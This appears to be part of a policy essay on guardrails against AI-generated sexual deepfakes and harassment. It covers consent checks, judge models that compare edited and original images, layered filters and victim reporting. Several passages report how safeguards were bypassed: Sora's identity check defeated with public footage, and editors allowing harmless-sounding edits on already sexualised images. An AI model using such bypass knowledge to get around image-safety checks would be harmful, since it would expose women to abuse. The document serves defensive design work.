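The controls failed in several ways. *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reports that the company Reality Defender got past the identity check within 24 hours, using public footage of executives and entertainers, and succeeded with every person it tried. Reality Defender sells deepfake detection, so it benefits from such findings, and OpenAI replied that the researchers had built a sophisticated system. But a determined stalker may also have plenty of footage of his target.

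Other people bypassed the permission system altogether. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had never opted in, and that OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards. Futurism's *It's Just a Jake* reports that the journalist Taylor Lorenz said her stalker was using Sora to make videos of her.

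Broad permission caused trouble too. The journalist Katie Notopoulos let anyone use her likeness, and a stranger made a video in which she appeared pregnant. His profile was full of similar videos of other women, which she recognised as fetish content. Willison (2025) doubts that any classifier could cover the full range of fetishes. Narrower permission would help more than a classifier, because a woman who lets strangers put her in a comedy sketch hasn't agreed to every change to her body. Sora later offered stricter settings that limited major changes to a person's appearance, but figures on how well they worked are hard to find. OpenAI closed the app on 26 April 2026 and said that developers' access would end on 24 September (*What to know about the Sora discontinuation*).

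In July 2026 Meta tried the opposite default by letting people tag any adult's public Instagram account and use that person's likeness in AI images. Account holders had to opt out, and Meta didn't notify them when somebody used their likeness, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). Meta said the tool had protections against sexual images of real people. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members to opt out, and the talent agency CAA called for documented consent. Meta withdrew the feature three days after launch, saying in an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) that it had "missed the mark".

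Opting out works particularly badly against gendered abuse because it protects only women who have heard of the feature, and a woman whose former partner wants to humiliate her may not have an account.

Other controls work outside the image generator. *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes tools that help creators find and report unauthorised copies of themselves, but these tools act only after the copies are published. *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on the Human Consent Registry, where anyone can set rules for how AI may use their identity. A registry works only if developers consult it, and evidence of how many do is hard to find.

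In China, some platforms pay people for the use of their faces in AI-generated dramas. *Rent your face for AI dramas?* (Li, 2026) reports that applicants upload photographs, verify their identity and sign an agreement on permitted uses. A single short video can earn an ordinary person about 100 yuan ($15). One 25-year-old decided against it because of security concerns. The platforms show that companies can record detailed permissions when they have a commercial reason to, although a signed agreement doesn't prove that they enforce the limits.

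### Comparing the result with the original

Once the editor has made a picture, the service can compare it with the original to see what changed. The benchmark *UniSAFE* (2026) does something similar by giving a judge model the request and both pictures, and asking whether the edited picture contains harmful content. The judge uses the original to identify what is new, bases its decision on the edited picture regardless of what the user intended, and rates the risk from 1 to 3. A commercial editor could run such a judge before returning the picture, though this would add time and cost.

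The judge needs a definition of added sexualisation that covers more than bare skin. It should include every kind of change that users requested in the Delft study of Grok, as well as the removal of a hijab. The definition will still miss some abuse, because an image made for a stranger's fetish may look like an ordinary picture of a pregnant woman.

In BODYBENCH, Qiwei and colleagues judge a nudified picture on three measures: how sexualised it is, how natural it looks and whether the person is recognisable. These measures make sense for estimating harm, but an AI image editor shouldn't require all three before it blocks an edit. A clumsy fake nude can still humiliate a woman at work. A changed face shouldn't make an undressing request acceptable either, since an abuser can put the original face back.

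### Earlier requests and the moment of publication

A guardrail that compares an edited image only with the uploaded one can miss earlier sexualisation. If a user uploads an image that somebody has already sexualised and asks for a brighter background, the new edit adds nothing sexual. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested how image editors handle harmless-sounding requests on unsafe pictures. Gemini and GPT allowed more than 75% of these requests, although they reacted more strongly to sexual pictures than to other kinds.

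Within one conversation, the service can keep the first photograph. If the user saves a result and uploads it in a new conversation, the service would have to recognise the image as one it had produced. OpenAI had internal search tools for tracing videos back to Sora, which suggests that this is feasible. This method can't work for pictures from another company's editor, and it requires the service to keep records of private images for some time.

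Fontana and colleagues recommend checking whether an edit sexualises a real person before a platform publishes it. A public reply like Grok's justifies a stricter threshold than a private result. The platform could hold doubtful pictures for human review, or return them privately and disable the share button. Neither measure stops someone from saving a picture and posting it elsewhere, so the check before publication can't replace the earlier ones.

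### How much a second layer adds

Suppose a service receives 1,000 abusive requests, and its first layer misses 100. The company can choose between two second layers. Each also misses 100 when tested alone on all 1,000 requests, so they look equally good.

| Second layer | Missed among the 100 that passed the first | Missed among the other 900 | Abusive requests that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
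| Its errors are unrelated to the first layer's | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| It has the same blind spots as the first | 60 | 40 | 60 |

The company needs the miss rate for requests that have already passed the first layer:

share that passes both = first layer's miss rate × second layer's miss rate on those misses

If two layers each miss 10% of abuse and their errors are unrelated, 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% gets past both. If they share blind spots, so that the second layer misses 60% of what the first missed, the figure is 0.10 × 0.60 = 6%. That is six times as much abuse, although each layer still misses 10% when tested separately.

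Two nudity detectors would probably resemble the second row. The errors of a nudity detector and a comparison with the original picture should overlap less, because the detector never receives the original. A consent check uses different information from both. Published figures on this overlap are hard to find, but a company can measure it by running every layer on every test request, even after one layer has blocked the request.

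Making the layers more varied also causes more false alarms. Suppose each of two layers wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable requests. Together they block 1.99% if their errors are unrelated, but only 1% if they make exactly the same mistakes.

### The equivalent for harassing text

When a chatbot drafts a message for a man to send to his former girlfriend, the closest thing to consent is whether she wants to hear from him. There is no original photograph to compare the message with, but three kinds of evidence can help: who the target is, how the user is connected to her, and how often he writes about her.

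An insult that harms nobody when it is about a fictional queen might do harm when it is addressed to a named colleague. Asking a chatbot once for help with an apology to a former girlfriend is ordinary. If the user mentions that she has blocked him and asks for a thirtieth version, the chatbot has good reason to stop drafting messages to her, however polite they are. It could explain why and suggest that he respect her decision.

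Whether the user received a message or wants to send it also matters. A filter that makes this distinction could be strict about new messages without blocking survivors who need to quote abuse. The distinction wouldn't help with the spyware questions that survivors and abusers both ask.

A chatbot usually has only the user's account of the relationship. He can call his former girlfriend his wife, leave out a court order or change her name in each conversation. He may describe himself as the victim, and sometimes that will be true. Keeping a record of every person a user mentions would make repeated attempts against the same person easier to detect, but it would create a detailed record of the private lives of people who have never used the service. A reasonable compromise is to record only blocked attempts against a target, and to keep those records for a limited period.

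### Repeat requesters, launch tests and reports

Limits on accounts are worthwhile because repeat requesters made more than half of the abusive images in the Delft study. However, suspending accounts based only on the number of blocks would punish many innocent people. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 2% of acceptable edits, and the service suspends anyone with three blocks. If the errors are independent, about 32% of users who make 100 acceptable edits would be suspended. A shop that sells lingerie would probably be suspended sooner because its pictures resemble one another.

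The service could instead slow down an account after several blocks and have a person review the record before suspending it. Repeated attempts to target the same woman should count for more than scattered blocks on unrelated pictures. Fontana and colleagues also want platforms to identify people whom users target repeatedly, which could reveal a campaign spread over many accounts. They expect restrictions on repeat requesters to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

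Before launch, the company should set a maximum miss rate for each kind of edit. It would need to test roughly 300 varied requests of each kind, with no misses, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The Delft team found 11 kinds of sexualising request, so a full test would need about 3,300 requests. The company could start by keeping results private and allow public posting only after checking how the editor performs with real users. It should also be able to switch the feature off quickly, as Meta did.

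A victim needs to be able to report a picture without opening an account or proving that she is famous. The reporting form should accept her original photograph as well as the fake. Fingerprints of known fakes don't stop new ones, but with the original, the service could recognise the photograph whenever anyone uploads it and refuse to make further sexual edits. This wouldn't protect her other pictures, and the service would need to prevent people from using the form to block pictures that aren't theirs.

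The reporting page should also direct people to support, which participants in the SVRI discussion listed among survivors' needs. Going to the police is often not enough. Arora and colleagues cite figures from Mexico City's women's ministry showing that about 95% of 3,205 investigations of digital sexual violence between 2020 and 2024 never reached the judicial stage.

### Survivors' part in writing the rules

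Survivors and specialists can also notice what a policy leaves out. A stalking counsellor might ask whether a notice about withdrawn consent would alert a violent partner. Marina Meira of the digital rights group Derechos Digitales told the SVRI panel that affected groups "must hold real power in design, evaluation, and governance". In practice, this could mean paying them, showing them the test results and letting them delay a launch. They have very little power if developers consult them only once, after the product is finished.

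Feminist organisations built OlimpIA, a Mexican chatbot for survivors. Arora and colleagues describe how it guides people through legal, psychological and emotional support. They interviewed six survivors, only two of whom had experienced AI-generated abuse, so their study offers insight into survivors' needs but can't show how common those needs are.

Specialists can contribute examples as well as written rules. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model that stores earlier decisions with the reasons for them. For each new picture, it retrieves the most similar case and uses it as a guide. With 16 training pictures per policy, this method gave GPT-4o an overall F1 score of 73 out of 100, up from 58 with written definitions. For harassment, GPT-4o's score rose only from 67 to 69, and Claude 3 Sonnet's fell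 from 43 to 41.

These were older models, but the result suggests that a few examples may not be enough to teach a filter what harassment looks like. The examples don't have to be real abuse images. A survivor could describe what happened to her, and the company could illustrate her account with invented people.

### Objections to the design

Privacy advocates could reasonably object that a consent system would lead to mass face recognition. The strength of that objection depends on what the service compares. Checking whether a user's live video matches one uploaded photograph takes a single comparison. Searching a national database for the person in a photograph is far more intrusive and causes more errors. If software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, a search through 10 million faces will produce about ten wrong matches.

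The design doesn't need such a database. If a sexualising edit requires permission, a woman who has never registered anywhere is protected because she has given none. Only people who want such an edit have to show their faces, and the service can delete the face data after the check. They would still lose some anonymity. Ostrovsky quotes the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding, who favours verified identities on such platforms but accepts that people in the West value anonymity. A leak could be disastrous for a sex worker who hides her work from her family.

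Clothing shops have a strong commercial interest in realistic edits of people. Reuters' *Fashion's AI era* (2026) reports that AI-generated models can cut the cost of fashion pictures by 90% or more compared with photo shoots. A swimwear company could register its models' permissions once and edit thousands of pictures under those permissions. A customer trying on a bikini could use the live face check. This adds some work, but shops that photograph real models already need contracts with them.

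Medicine is harder to accommodate in a public app. A surgeon might want to show a patient the likely result of breast reconstruction, which requires an intimate edit of a real person's image. A separate service for verified clinics that requires the patient's recorded consent would be more suitable than an exception for anyone who mentions surgery. Evidence on how current filters affect such work is hard to find.

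In principle, the design gives consenting adults more freedom than a total ban on nudity, but it makes the identity check the only thing stopping an abuser from making a nude image of a woman who never agreed. Reality Defender passed Sora's check with every person it tried, so a general image editor shouldn't yet allow nude edits based on a face check alone. It could allow swimwear, where a mistake does less harm, and leave explicit work to specialist services that also check identity documents and contact everyone in the picture.

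These checks don't cover downloaded models, but the social network where an abuser posts the resulting image could still run part of the comparison. If he posts it as a reply to the woman's own photograph, the network has both images and can detect that he has digitally undressed her. It would have much more trouble finding the original if he posted the fake elsewhere on the site, and it could do nothing about a copy he emailed to her employer.
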